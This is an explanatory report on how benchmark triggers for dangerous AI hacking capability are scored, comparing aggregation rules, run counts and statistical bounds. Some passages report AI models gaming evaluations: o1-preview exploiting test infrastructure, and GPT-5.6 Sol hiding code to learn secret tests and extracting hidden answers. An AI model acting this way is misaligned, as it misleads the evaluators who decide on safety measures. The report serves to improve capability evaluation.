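# Benchmark-based capability thresholds for AI, and how to count tasks that are rarely solved

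## What a benchmark trigger is and how hacking tasks are scored

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model, set in advance, at which a law or a developer's safety policy requires further action, such as stronger security around the model or limits on who may use it. The largest AI developers have such thresholds in their policies, and so do some laws. Because nobody can observe a dangerous ability directly, each threshold needs a trigger, which is a test, usually a score with a cut-off, that the developer or regulator uses to decide whether to treat the threshold as reached.

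Hacking ability is usually scored with exercises that a model either solves or fails. The hardest exercises matter most because they are closest to what a skilled attacker does, but a model may solve them only occasionally. Suppose a model attempts a very hard exercise ten times, starting fresh each time, and succeeds once. It passes if the rule counts any success, but not if the rule requires success in most attempts. Each rule fits some attackers. Someone who can retry freely needs only one success, while someone whose first failure alerts the defenders needs better odds than one in ten. If a law or policy refers only to a model "capable of" an attack, whoever runs the test has to choose the rule.

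### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger of this kind has four parts:

- the harm that its authors fear;
- the capability threshold, in words;
- the benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks that stands in for the ability;
- the cut-off, together with an aggregation rule, which turns the results of many runs on many tasks into one score or a yes-or-no verdict.

A task is one item in the benchmark, and a run is a model's single attempt at a task from a fresh start. The solve rate is the probability that a single run solves a given task. Testers estimate it by dividing successes by runs, so the model in the example above has an estimated solve rate of 10%.

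*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025), written by test designers at the company Pattern Labs, builds a trigger step by step. In its example, an official must decide whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The official fears that software developers employed at critical infrastructure, with no training in security, will use the system to attack their own workplace. These insiders already know the site, so the system's skill at scouting it from outside doesn't matter. They lack the ability to move from one computer to the next inside the network while running malicious code. The trigger is met if the system's code achieves this movement and causes damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time.

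A system can average 10% by succeeding in one run out of ten on every network, or by succeeding in every run on one network out of ten and never on the rest. The first system threatens every site if its user runs it repeatedly, while the second seriously threatens only a few. Distinguishing the two requires an aggregation rule. Gekker and colleagues assign the number of runs to the wider risk assessment and leave it out of their advice on designing single tests. They also say that whether a model that succeeds at 5% of the tasks is dangerous depends on the threat in question.

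### Capture-the-flag challenges

Most tasks in hacking benchmarks are capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, in which a player has to find a hidden string, the flag. Human teams solve them in competitions, and *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) turned 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions into a benchmark. Each task has a description, some starter files and an evaluator, a program that compares the submitted answer with the true flag. In the task MOTP, for example, the target is a website with a login page. The starter files leak the administrator's name and password and contain a programming error that lets an attacker skip the one-time codes. A model scores 1 if it exploits both weaknesses to get the flag, and 0 otherwise.

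The model works through an agent scaffold, software that passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. The model issues one command at a time and reads the result before issuing the next, until it submits an answer or reaches a limit. In the main Cybench experiments, the limit was 15 steps. The result of a run depends partly on this limit, since a model that fails a task may solve it under a longer one.

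Scoring each task 0 or 1 hides near misses, so Zhang and colleagues also split tasks into subtasks with their own questions, such as which file contains the weakness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, solved 17.5% of the tasks without guidance but answered 43.9% of the subtasks. Gekker and colleagues link the unguided score to the concern that a model could attack on its own, and the subtask score to the concern that it could help a human attacker past particular obstacles.

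Runs of the same model differ because a language model normally draws each next word from a probability distribution. Two runs with identical instructions diverge at the first different choice, and the difference grows over a long task. In one run on a task named Urgent, OpenAI's GPT-4o ended every command with the line break that the terminal required, and the commands worked. In another run it left out the line break, so the terminal did nothing. The model took eight more steps to correct the mistake and later repeated it.

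The score therefore depends on how many runs the testers count. With one run per task, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench, or five tasks. With three runs per task, counting the best, it solved 17.5%, or seven. The extra runs did not change Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score, but when it had the subtasks as guidance, the hardest task it solved went from one that took the fastest human team 11 minutes to one that took 52. Newer systems have overtaken these models, but the number of runs still affects the score of any model with tasks that it solves only some of the time.

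A model may also fail a task because the testers did not draw out its full ability. Doing so, through tools, prompts, training and computing budget, is called elicitation. On one Cybench task, GPT-4o found the whole flag when the scaffold required it to write down reflections between commands. When the scaffold allowed only commands, it failed in all three runs, submitting just a fragment of the flag each time. According to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, the lack of standard elicitation makes it hard to compare results between companies.

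Successes can also mislead. In an early version of Cybench, the agent could reach the target server with a single administrative command because the researchers had placed the agent and the server in the same environment. OpenAI's o1-preview completed a broken challenge by exploiting a weakness in the test infrastructure. Gekker and colleagues cite a model that produced the correct flag without opening the file that contained it, evidently from memory of a published solution. A rule that counts any success is especially vulnerable to such cases, and someone has to read the logs of successful runs before relying on them.

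### Grading difficulty by human solve time

A score means little without a measure of how hard the tasks are. Zhang and colleagues measure difficulty by first-solve time, which is how long the first human team took to solve the challenge in the original competition. Across Cybench it ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. It is based on how people performed, unlike the points that organisers assign beforehand. It also matched the models' results well, since in 2024 no model working without guidance solved a task with a first-solve time above 11 minutes.

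These first-solve times are rough. For one competition the researchers found no published first-solve times, only timestamps of each team's solutions. They used the fastest time among the eight teams that solved every challenge, counted from the start of the event. This method misses any faster team outside the eight and includes hours spent on other challenges first. For MOTP they found an announcement of the first solves 4 hours and 52 minutes into the contest. They recorded 52 minutes because they assumed that the organisers had released the challenge four hours in, partly because the organisers labelled it easy. If they had assumed release at the start, the task would count as more than five times as hard. Gekker and colleagues also object that some cryptography challenges require hours of trying out keys by computer, which takes little skill. A trigger based on the hardest task solved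 can therefore depend on one unreliable time. *Introducing SOLVE+*, from the testing company Irregular, describes an alternative difficulty score, which the company first developed for single tasks and then extended to whole operations.

### Cyber ranges

A CTF challenge usually tests one skill, while a real intrusion requires many. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an attack takes many linked steps, such as finding a way in, stealing a password and moving to another machine. Testers may count only complete attacks, or they may give credit for progress. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* describes scoring by predetermined checkpoints, with automatic graders that review the logs if there are hundreds or thousands of runs.

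In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a case of rare success on its range "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 3 of 10 runs and got through 22 steps on average. The range counts as solved under an any-solve rule, which requires only one successful run. The solve rate over the same ten runs is 30%, and average progress is about 69%.

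Ranges usually contain no defenders, a weakness the Frontier Model Forum notes. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) tested how much this matters by adding AI agents that defend the network, and attacking agents' success rates fell from 41–100% to 0–55%. Many real networks are not watched as closely as these were, but the result still bears on retries. One success in ten looks alarming on the assumption that a failed run has no consequences for the attacker, as is the case in an undefended range.

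### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Regulators could avoid these difficulties by counting training compute, the number of floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) used to train a model. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes the advantages of this measure. It is simple and objective, and a developer knows it before training begins, so a law can impose duties on the training itself. It also tracks the developer's ability to pay for compliance, since computing power is expensive. Capabilities, by contrast, can be measured only by testing a finished or partly trained model.

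A fixed compute threshold, such as the 10^25 or 10^26 operations used in law, gets worse at catching dangerous models each year, because better algorithms extract more ability from the same compute. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a formula could lower the threshold over time. They also point out that a developer could release a model just below the threshold and somebody else could then train it past that point. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats training compute as an example of how a proxy can go wrong, and warns that general capability scores can also miss dangerous systems, because a system trained on specialised data may be dangerous in one area but score poorly overall.

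The public ultimately cares about risk, the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, show how other industries limit it directly. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A risk threshold for AI might cap the increase in the probability that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably, so capability thresholds are a compromise, because capability is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than compute is.

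| Threshold | Unit | What it misses | Use that Koessler and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Operations used in training | Better algorithms, later training, specialised systems | First filter for closer scrutiny |
| Capability | Ability shown in tests | Number and willingness of attackers, strength of defences | Main trigger for safety measures |
| Risk | Likelihood and severity of harm | Little in principle, but estimates are unreliable | Guide for setting capability thresholds |

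The Forum's report similarly uses compute as an initial signal, followed by a comparison against a reference model. It also lists outcome thresholds, which are based on how much a model helps bring about a specified threat scenario.

### Missed and false triggers

A missed trigger occurs when a test fails to detect a dangerous ability that a model has. A false trigger occurs when the test indicates an ability that the model lacks or that poses no real danger. Gekker and colleagues write that a miss can lead to a decision with grave consequences, while an overly strict test restricts useful models and reduces trust, so that people may disregard the result when a real danger appears. More runs under an any-solve rule reduce misses, but they also make it more likely that a fluke or a leaked answer counts as a solve.

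Which error matters more depends partly on what the test is for. A test meant to rule out a capability uses tasks that are easier than the harm but necessary for it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) gives an example from biology. Testers cannot watch whether an amateur builds a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can give the model a multiple-choice exam on synthesising a pathogen. A model that fails the exam is unlikely to be much help in the laboratory. A pass is much weaker evidence that the model would help, because answering questions is not laboratory work. Failure is reassuring only if the model had every chance to succeed, which is a reason to give it strong tools and many runs, and to count the task as solved if any run succeeds. If a model solves a task in one run out of ten, a test with a single run will miss that ability 90% of the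 time.

To show that a model has a capability, testers use tasks close to the real harm, such as taking over a whole simulated network. Success is strong evidence of the capability, but failure is only weak evidence against it, since the task may have been harder than many real attacks. One success can be enough if testers can confirm from the log that the model solved the task legitimately, though repeated runs are needed to measure how reliable the ability is. Showing that a model lacks a capability is harder. Gekker and colleagues ask how many similar challenges a model would have to fail before testers could conclude that it cannot find other weaknesses of the same type, but they give no number.

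Developers cannot test constantly, so they may also miss a model passing the capability threshold between two tests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the usual remedy, a safety buffer, in which developers set a cut-off at a test result that indicates the model is still some distance short of the threshold. A cut-off set below the capability threshold to prompt closer assessment is called an alert threshold.

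### Fixing the rule before the test

Gekker and colleagues advise that everyone concerned agree on the threshold while designing the test, not after seeing the results. Experts who review the results should be able to agree on whether the model has passed the threshold. Similarly, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same determination. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit beforehand prevents a company from claiming in hindsight that a risk was acceptable, which it has strong incentives to do. They concede that the pressure may then shift to the risk estimate, which the company has an incentive to keep low. Benchmark triggers have the same weakness. If a policy fixes the cut-off but not the number of runs, the tools or the aggregation rule, a developer can stay below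 the cut-off by testing less thoroughly, and two honest evaluators can disagree.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 report on current practice, by contrast, recommends cumulative evidence from several evaluations, because one result will seldom settle whether a model has reached a cyber threshold. It finds that developers' thresholds have converged on two concerns: a model that significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a system that executes a whole attack without human intervention. Strong indicators include discovering a previously unknown software flaw, developing complex malware and attacking a hardened target autonomously. The report acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is sufficient, and that developers must use their own judgement in interpreting words such as "significant".

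This caution is reasonable, given leaked solutions, broken tasks and absent defenders, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell which result would have changed the verdict. A fixed benchmark trigger that obliges the developer to carry out the wider assessment would keep some of the caution while making the decision easier to check. However, the wording of the thresholds gives little help in designing one. The Forum's table of wordings, current to January 2026, covers Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and none of the wordings includes a success rate. Only Meta's mentions frequency, in the phrase "reliable exploitation" of critical flaws, and the table gives no figure for "reliable".

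## How the aggregation rule decides whether a trigger is met

The aggregation rule alone can decide whether a duty applies. Suppose a model attempts ten hacking tasks ten times each. From the easiest task to the hardest, it succeeds 10, 10, 9, 8, 5, 3, 1, 1, 0 and 0 times. The developer's policy requires stronger security if the model scores at least 60% on the benchmark.

### Five rules applied to the same hundred runs

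In the table below, n is the number of runs on a task (here ten), c is the number of those runs that succeeded, and C(a,b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each rule gives every task a value between 0 and 1, and the score is the average of these values. The last rule uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs solves a task, with k = 5.

| Rule | Value of one task | Score on all ten tasks | Score on the four hardest | Reaches 60% on all ten? |
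|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean solve rate (pass@1) | c/n | 47% | 5% | No |
| Solved in at least half the runs | 1 if c/n ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 | 50% | 0% | No |
| Any-solve | 1 if c ≥ 1, otherwise 0 | 80% | 50% | Yes |
| Solved in every run | 1 if c = n, otherwise 0 | 20% | 0% | No |
| pass@5 | 1 − C(n−c,5)/C(n,5) | 69.1% | 25% | Yes |

Two of the five rules require the developer to act, although the model's results are the same in every row. The rules agree on the two tasks the model always solves and the two it never solves, but differ on the six it sometimes solves.

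Two of the tasks were solved in only one run each. If those two runs out of a hundred had failed, the mean would have dropped only from 47% to 45%, but the any-solve score would have dropped from 80% to exactly 60%. Pass@5 would have dropped from 69.1% to 59.1%, just below the cut-off, so the trigger would not have been met under that rule.

The rules differ most on the four hardest tasks, where the mean is 5% and the any-solve score is 50%. A benchmark with only expert-level tasks will often produce a similar gap.

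### Estimating pass@k

The formula for pass@5 comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested OpenAI's Codex on 164 short programming problems. Chen and colleagues ran the model 200 times on each problem and used the results to calculate pass@k, the share of problems that an average batch of k runs would solve at least once. They point out that the more obvious method, running the model only k times on each problem and counting the problems solved at least once, can give results that vary a lot from one batch of runs to the next.

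In the ten-task example, each task has ten runs, which gives C(10,5) = 252 possible batches of five. If one run succeeded, 126 of these batches contain only failures, so the estimated pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. With three successes, only 21 batches contain only failures, and the estimate rises to 91.7%. With five successes, it is 99.6%. The average estimate across the ten tasks is 69.1%.

Chen and colleagues show that putting the observed solve rate into the formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k gives estimates that are too low on average. The formula raises one minus the solve rate to a power, so random errors in the rate do not cancel out. For a task with one success in ten runs, it gives 41%, compared with 50% from the counting method. For the whole example, it gives 66.2% instead of 69.1%. The counting method is unbiased, but its estimates can still be far off when there are few runs.

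The choice of k matters as much as the choice of formula. The model in the example scores 57% on pass@2 and 62% on pass@3, so the developer has to act if the policy is based on three attempts but not if it is based on two. At k = 10 the formula gives 80%, the same as the any-solve rule, because the only possible batch contains all ten runs. The formula cannot estimate pass@k when k is larger than the number of runs.

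The formula also assumes that the runs are interchangeable. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), this holds when earlier runs leave the outside state unchanged. If a failed run locks an account on the target, or a successful one leaves a working password there, the order of the runs matters and the calculation no longer applies.

Testers should choose k before they set up the model, because the best temperature setting can depend on k. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into each choice of word. For one small version of Codex, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best pass@1 and 0.8 the best pass@100. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, which helps when only one of them has to work. A model set up to do well on a single attempt may therefore score below its best when testers count any success in a hundred attempts.

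### Scores that rise with the number of runs

An any-solve score depends on how many times the developer runs each task. If a model has a solve rate of p on a task and its runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 2% solve rate, a developer has an 18% chance of reporting the task as solved after 10 runs and an 87% chance after 100.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 40 tasks in a single run. With ten runs per task, it has a 9.6% chance of solving any given task at least once, so testers who count those tasks as solved can expect about 3.8 of them. With 100 runs per task, they can expect about 25. The expected mean solve rate is 1% in both cases.

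Real models' scores also rise steeply with more attempts. Codex solved 28.8% of Chen and colleagues' programming problems with one attempt at each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts at each if one success was enough.

Hacking tests have used very different numbers of attempts per task (k). *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists k = 3 for Cybench, k = 10 for the joint UK and US government test of OpenAI's o1, k = 12 for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and k = 30 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A task with a 2% solve rate would add 0.22 points to the score at k = 12 and 0.45 points at k = 30. A reader who compared the two developers' scores directly would therefore mistake some of the effect of extra attempts for a difference between the models.

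Wei and colleagues recommend that testers raise the number of attempts until the score stops rising, and that they show it has stopped. In their own tests, scores rose more slowly with each extra attempt. Their advice is good for most tasks, but a levelling curve can mislead when success is rare. Over the first ten attempts, a task with a 1% solve rate adds only about 0.09 points to the score, which is easy to overlook. Such a task needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

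The any-solve rule is still useful if the policy states the number of runs, as in "solved at least once in 100 runs".

### Discovery and reliability

Some uses of AI require success every time. For a company that handles millions of requests, an agent that gets a refund right once in eight tries is of little use. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tested models as customer service agents that change orders and book flights, and introduced pass^k, the probability that all of k runs succeed. The paper estimates this as C(c,k)/C(n,k), the share of k-run batches that contain only successes. In the ten-task example, pass^5 is 27.3%, compared with 69.1% for pass@5.

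On the shopping tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single runs but had a pass^8 of only about 25%. If every task had a solve rate of 61%, the chance of eight successes in a row would be about 2%. The actual figure is much higher because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others much less often. The mean solve rate doesn't show this difference, which matters for a capability threshold because a model that breaks into one type of system every time poses a different threat from one that occasionally breaks into any type.

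*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes pass@k as an upper bound on success under repeated attempts and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. Because the two rules measure different things, they can rank models differently. Moving the cut-off changes how many models pass but not their ranking, so a regulator cannot always use it to correct for choosing the wrong rule.

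*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found that model rankings changed with the aggregation rule on a benchmark of 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, at 93.89%, but a pass^20 of only 17.60%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.53%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single runs and second on pass^20. Scores on business tasks don't show who could carry out a cyberattack. But if a hacking benchmark produced the same pattern, a law would apply first to Kimi-K3 if it used pass@20 and to Claude Opus 5 if it used pass^20.

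*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with two sets of three tasks. The solve rates are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. The first set has the higher mean, 53% against 13%. With 20 attempts per task, though, the second set scores higher, about 84% against about 67%, because extra attempts add little on tasks that the model already solves most of the time or almost never solves, and help most on tasks in between.

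### Rules that take difficulty into account

All of these rules count easy and hard tasks equally. One remedy is to give harder tasks more weight. If the four hardest tasks in the example each count three times as much as the others, the mean solve rate falls from 47% to 28% and the any-solve score from 80% to 67%. The model still passes a 60% cut-off under the any-solve rule, but by a smaller margin. However, the weight of three is arbitrary, and a weight of six would lower the any-solve score to exactly 60%. Testers therefore have to fix the weights beforehand too.

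Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* proposes grouping tasks by difficulty. Testers run each task several times and plot the success rate at each difficulty level. The curve normally starts near 100% and falls towards zero as tasks get harder. The model's capability level is the difficulty level at which the curve crosses a success rate chosen in advance, such as 10%.

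Suppose the ten tasks in the example form five levels of two tasks each, with success rates of 100%, 85%, 40%, 10% and 0% from level 1 to level 5. The model is at level 4 if the required rate is 10%, and at level 2 if it is 50%. The level is easier to interpret than an overall average because it describes the hardest kind of task that the model can do with reasonable odds. Adding a hundred easy tasks to the benchmark would raise the average but leave the level unchanged. However, each level contains few runs, so a single run can change the result. If one of the two successes at level 4 had been a failure, the success rate would have been 5%, and the model would have missed the 10% requirement for that level.

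Irregular also explains how levels in several skills combine into a risk. An attack may be possible through different combinations of skills, each with its own minimum levels, and a model poses the risk if it meets all the minimums in at least one combination. If skills were averaged instead, excellent phishing emails could make up for an inability to move through a network. In Irregular's example of an AI that attacks large corporate networks on its own, a model that can only write phishing emails is irrelevant, but one that also has basic skill at exploiting flaws and moving between machines is much more dangerous.

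### The time horizon

Difficulty levels require somebody to decide which tasks belong together. The time horizon avoids this by measuring difficulty as the time a skilled human needs to complete a task. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate. The research organisation METR introduced the measure for software tasks, and UK AISI now also calculates it for hacking tasks.

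METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates a model's 50% time horizon. METR pays professionals to complete most of the tasks and uses the average time of their successful attempts as the task's length, or an estimate where it has no reliable times. It then runs the model about six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and uses the successes and failures to fit a falling S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

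In a March analysis of its own statistical choices, METR (2026) gives a curve that can be written as p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the predicted chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most likely. It groups similar tasks into families and weights each task by one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single unrelated task, rather than 16 times.

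The same curve gives the horizon for any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon. If h is 8 hours and β is 1, the 80% horizon is 2 hours and the 10% horizon is 72 hours. If β is 0.5 instead, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes and the 10% horizon is 648 hours. A trigger for rare success would need the 10% horizon, which depends most on guesswork because METR's set has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

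A model may always succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and always fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR gives the example of an agent based on GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest.

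Fitting one curve to all the results can lower a model's 50% horizon when the model improves on easy tasks. METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded in every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours. The real model's occasional failures on easy tasks had made the curve fall more gently, which raised the estimate for long tasks. If a policy imposed a duty at a 50% horizon of ten hours, the developer could avoid it by making the model more reliable at simple work.

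The critique *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, even though the model succeeded in roughly 60% of runs on tasks of one to two hours. The model had solved nothing in the two-to-four-hour range, and those failures pulled the curve below its results for shorter tasks.

METR acknowledges these problems. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, and leaving out publicly available tasks cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. In its March analysis, METR treats task selection as the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. In January, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of at least eight hours from 14 to 31. That same month, one of the method's main authors, writing for METR (2026), warned that many people overstate the method's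 precision. The horizon is a good way to follow progress over several years, but a poor basis for a legal duty that starts at an exact number of hours.

### Choosing k from the threat

A policy that uses pass@k needs to justify its choice of k, most naturally by the attack it is meant to prevent. Wei and colleagues distinguish targets that an attacker can reset from targets that retain the effects of earlier attempts. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can start again after every failure without the program's owner noticing. A website that locks an account after several wrong passwords does not allow this. Wei and colleagues use pass@k for resettable targets and set k to 1 for the others, since the attacker may get only one chance.

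Retrying helps only if the attacker can tell which attempt worked. An improved version of Codex, which Chen and colleagues trained on correct programs, solved 37.7% of its problems with one attempt. It solved 77.5% when automatic tests picked out a correct program from 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when the tests were replaced by choosing the attempt in which the model had the most confidence. Hackers can usually check their attempts, because a successful break-in gives them access and a correct key makes scrambled text readable. The case for pass@k is therefore stronger in cybersecurity than in areas such as laboratory advice, where a user may not learn that the advice was wrong until an experiment fails.

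An attacker facing a well-defended target may have to carry out the same operation on several machines without a visible failure. In that case, pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is a better measure than the probability of at least one success. If attempts are independent, an operation that works 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of succeeding ten times in a row.

But setting k to 1 for every defended target would be too lenient. Wei and colleagues note that attackers can study a target beforehand, build a copy of it and improve their system on the copy. The relevant figure is then the solve rate after rehearsal, which may be much higher than the rate testers measure with an unprepared model.

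Attackers can also move on to another victim. A failed break-in alerts one company's defenders but not necessarily anyone else's. If a criminal group attacks 100 companies with a 2% chance of success at each, it has an 87% chance of getting into at least one, provided the outcomes are independent. A large k is therefore appropriate for extortion, where almost any victim will do, even if the attacker gets only one chance at each company. It is not appropriate for an attack on a particular power grid. Two policies that address different threats could therefore both be right to use different values of k with the same benchmark.

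An attacker's budget can cap k. If a run costs $50 and the threat scenario assumes a criminal with $10,000, k is 200. Wei and colleagues similarly limited their experiments to eight hours on one advanced graphics processor, which cost less than $36. An open Qwen model started with a success rate of 58% on 36 hacking tasks written for secondary school students. Within the budget, the best strategy for targets that can be reset improved performance by more than 40% relative to that baseline.

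Letting the model rewrite its own instructions after each failure was the most effective strategy. It beat simple repetition, so a pass@k score from independent runs can underestimate an attacker who learns from mistakes. Wei and colleagues also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. Longer training improved its single-run score on the practice tasks, but its attempts became less varied and its pass@k was lower at larger values of k. Whether longer training made the model look more or less dangerous therefore depended on the aggregation rule.

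A budget does not settle every question, because an attacker can spend the same money on many short runs or a few long ones. But outsiders can challenge it by arguing, for example, that a criminal group would have $100,000 instead of $10,000, which is a more useful dispute than whether k should be 12 or 30. Developers could make such challenges easier by publishing the number of runs and successes for every task. Anyone could then recalculate the score under a different rule, for any k up to the number of runs.

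### Counting runs in which the model cheats

Every aggregation rule starts from a list of successes and failures, but testers sometimes disagree about how to score a run. Suppose in the ten-task example the model cheated in every run on the two tasks with no successes, for instance by finding the answer in a file the testers had forgotten to remove. If cheating counts as failure, the mean solve rate remains 47%. If the testers discard those runs, eight tasks are left and the mean is 59%. If they accept the answers, the mean is 67%, which passes the 60% cut-off.

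A real case arose in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same standard setup. In some runs, the model hid code in its draft answers that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

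| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The lowest figure put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest would have put it far ahead of both. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

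Counting cheating as failure makes sense for most software tasks, since a model that steals the answer has not shown that it can do the work. This rule can still underestimate the model, which might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. The case for the rule is weaker on a hacking benchmark, where a model that breaks into the grading system has not solved the assigned challenge but has found and exploited a real flaw. Testers should report such runs separately, because recording them as ordinary failures would hide evidence of the ability the trigger is supposed to detect. The number of such runs may also depend on the test itself, as METR believes that prompts and task wording affect how often a model cheats.

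METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of existing systems. It therefore judged that the model did not reach OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

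## Estimating success on tasks that models rarely finish

On the hardest tasks, a model usually succeeds in one run or none. A policy may depend on whether the model succeeds once in a hundred runs when testers have done only ten. Testers can report how uncertain their estimate is, or try to improve it by splitting the task into easier stages or extrapolating from tasks the model solves.

### What ten runs can show

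If a model fails a hacking task in all ten runs, its estimated solve rate is 0%, but a model with a true solve rate of 10% would also fail all ten runs 35% of the time. A confidence interval gives the range of solve rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Clopper-Pearson exact method sets the upper end at the solve rate that would give a result this low or lower only 2.5% of the time, and the lower end at the rate that would give a result this high or higher only 2.5% of the time.

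For zero successes in ten runs, the 95% interval runs from 0 to 30.8%, where the upper end solves (1 − p)^10 = 0.025. For one success in ten, it runs from 0.25% to 44.5%. For three in ten, which was Claude Mythos Preview's result on the range "The Last Ones", it runs from 6.7% to 65.2%. The intervals for zero and one success mostly overlap, but an any-solve rule counts the task as solved only in the second case.

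Testers who want to rule out a capability need only an upper limit, so they can put the whole 5% of permitted error on that side. After n failures and no successes, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, this is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. Ten failures give an exact limit of 26%, and a hundred give 3%.

| Solve rate to rule out with 95% confidence | Runs needed, all failures | Rule of three |
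|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

A single success raises the requirement. To rule out a solve rate of 1% after one success, testers need 473 runs instead of 299.

Pooling tasks gives an upper bound only on the average solve rate. If a model fails 40 tasks ten times each, the 400 failures put its mean solve rate below 0.75% with 95% confidence. The model could still solve one of those tasks 25% of the time and never solve the rest. A developer that reports only the pooled figure could miss an attack that the model can sometimes carry out.

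These calculations also require independent runs. Suppose testers perform 299 runs in ten batches, and a fault in the setup makes all the runs in a batch succeed or fail together. The 299 runs then provide only as much information as ten independent runs, and the upper limit on the success rate is 26% instead of 1%.

*MISR* (2024) tests whether a model reasons about itself as a means to some goal, for instance by modifying its own setup. No model passed the hardest versions of the tasks in any of ten attempts, and the paper concludes that the models of the time could not perform strong and potentially risky forms of such reasoning. Failures by several models on several tasks support this conclusion, but ten failures by one model on one task are too few to show inability, because they are compatible with success in a quarter of runs.

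More runs cannot correct for weak elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out its full ability. It gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a security benchmark. An upper limit on the success rate calculated from 299 failed runs applies only to the tools, prompts and time the model had in those runs, and an attacker may have better tools and prompts or more time.

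### Error bars for small samples

Most published error bars on AI benchmarks use the normal approximation, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the observed solve rate. The standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed solve rate and n is the number of attempts. With no successes, the standard error is zero, so the interval has no width and the result looks certain. With one success in ten attempts, the interval runs from −8.6% to 28.6%, although a solve rate cannot be negative.

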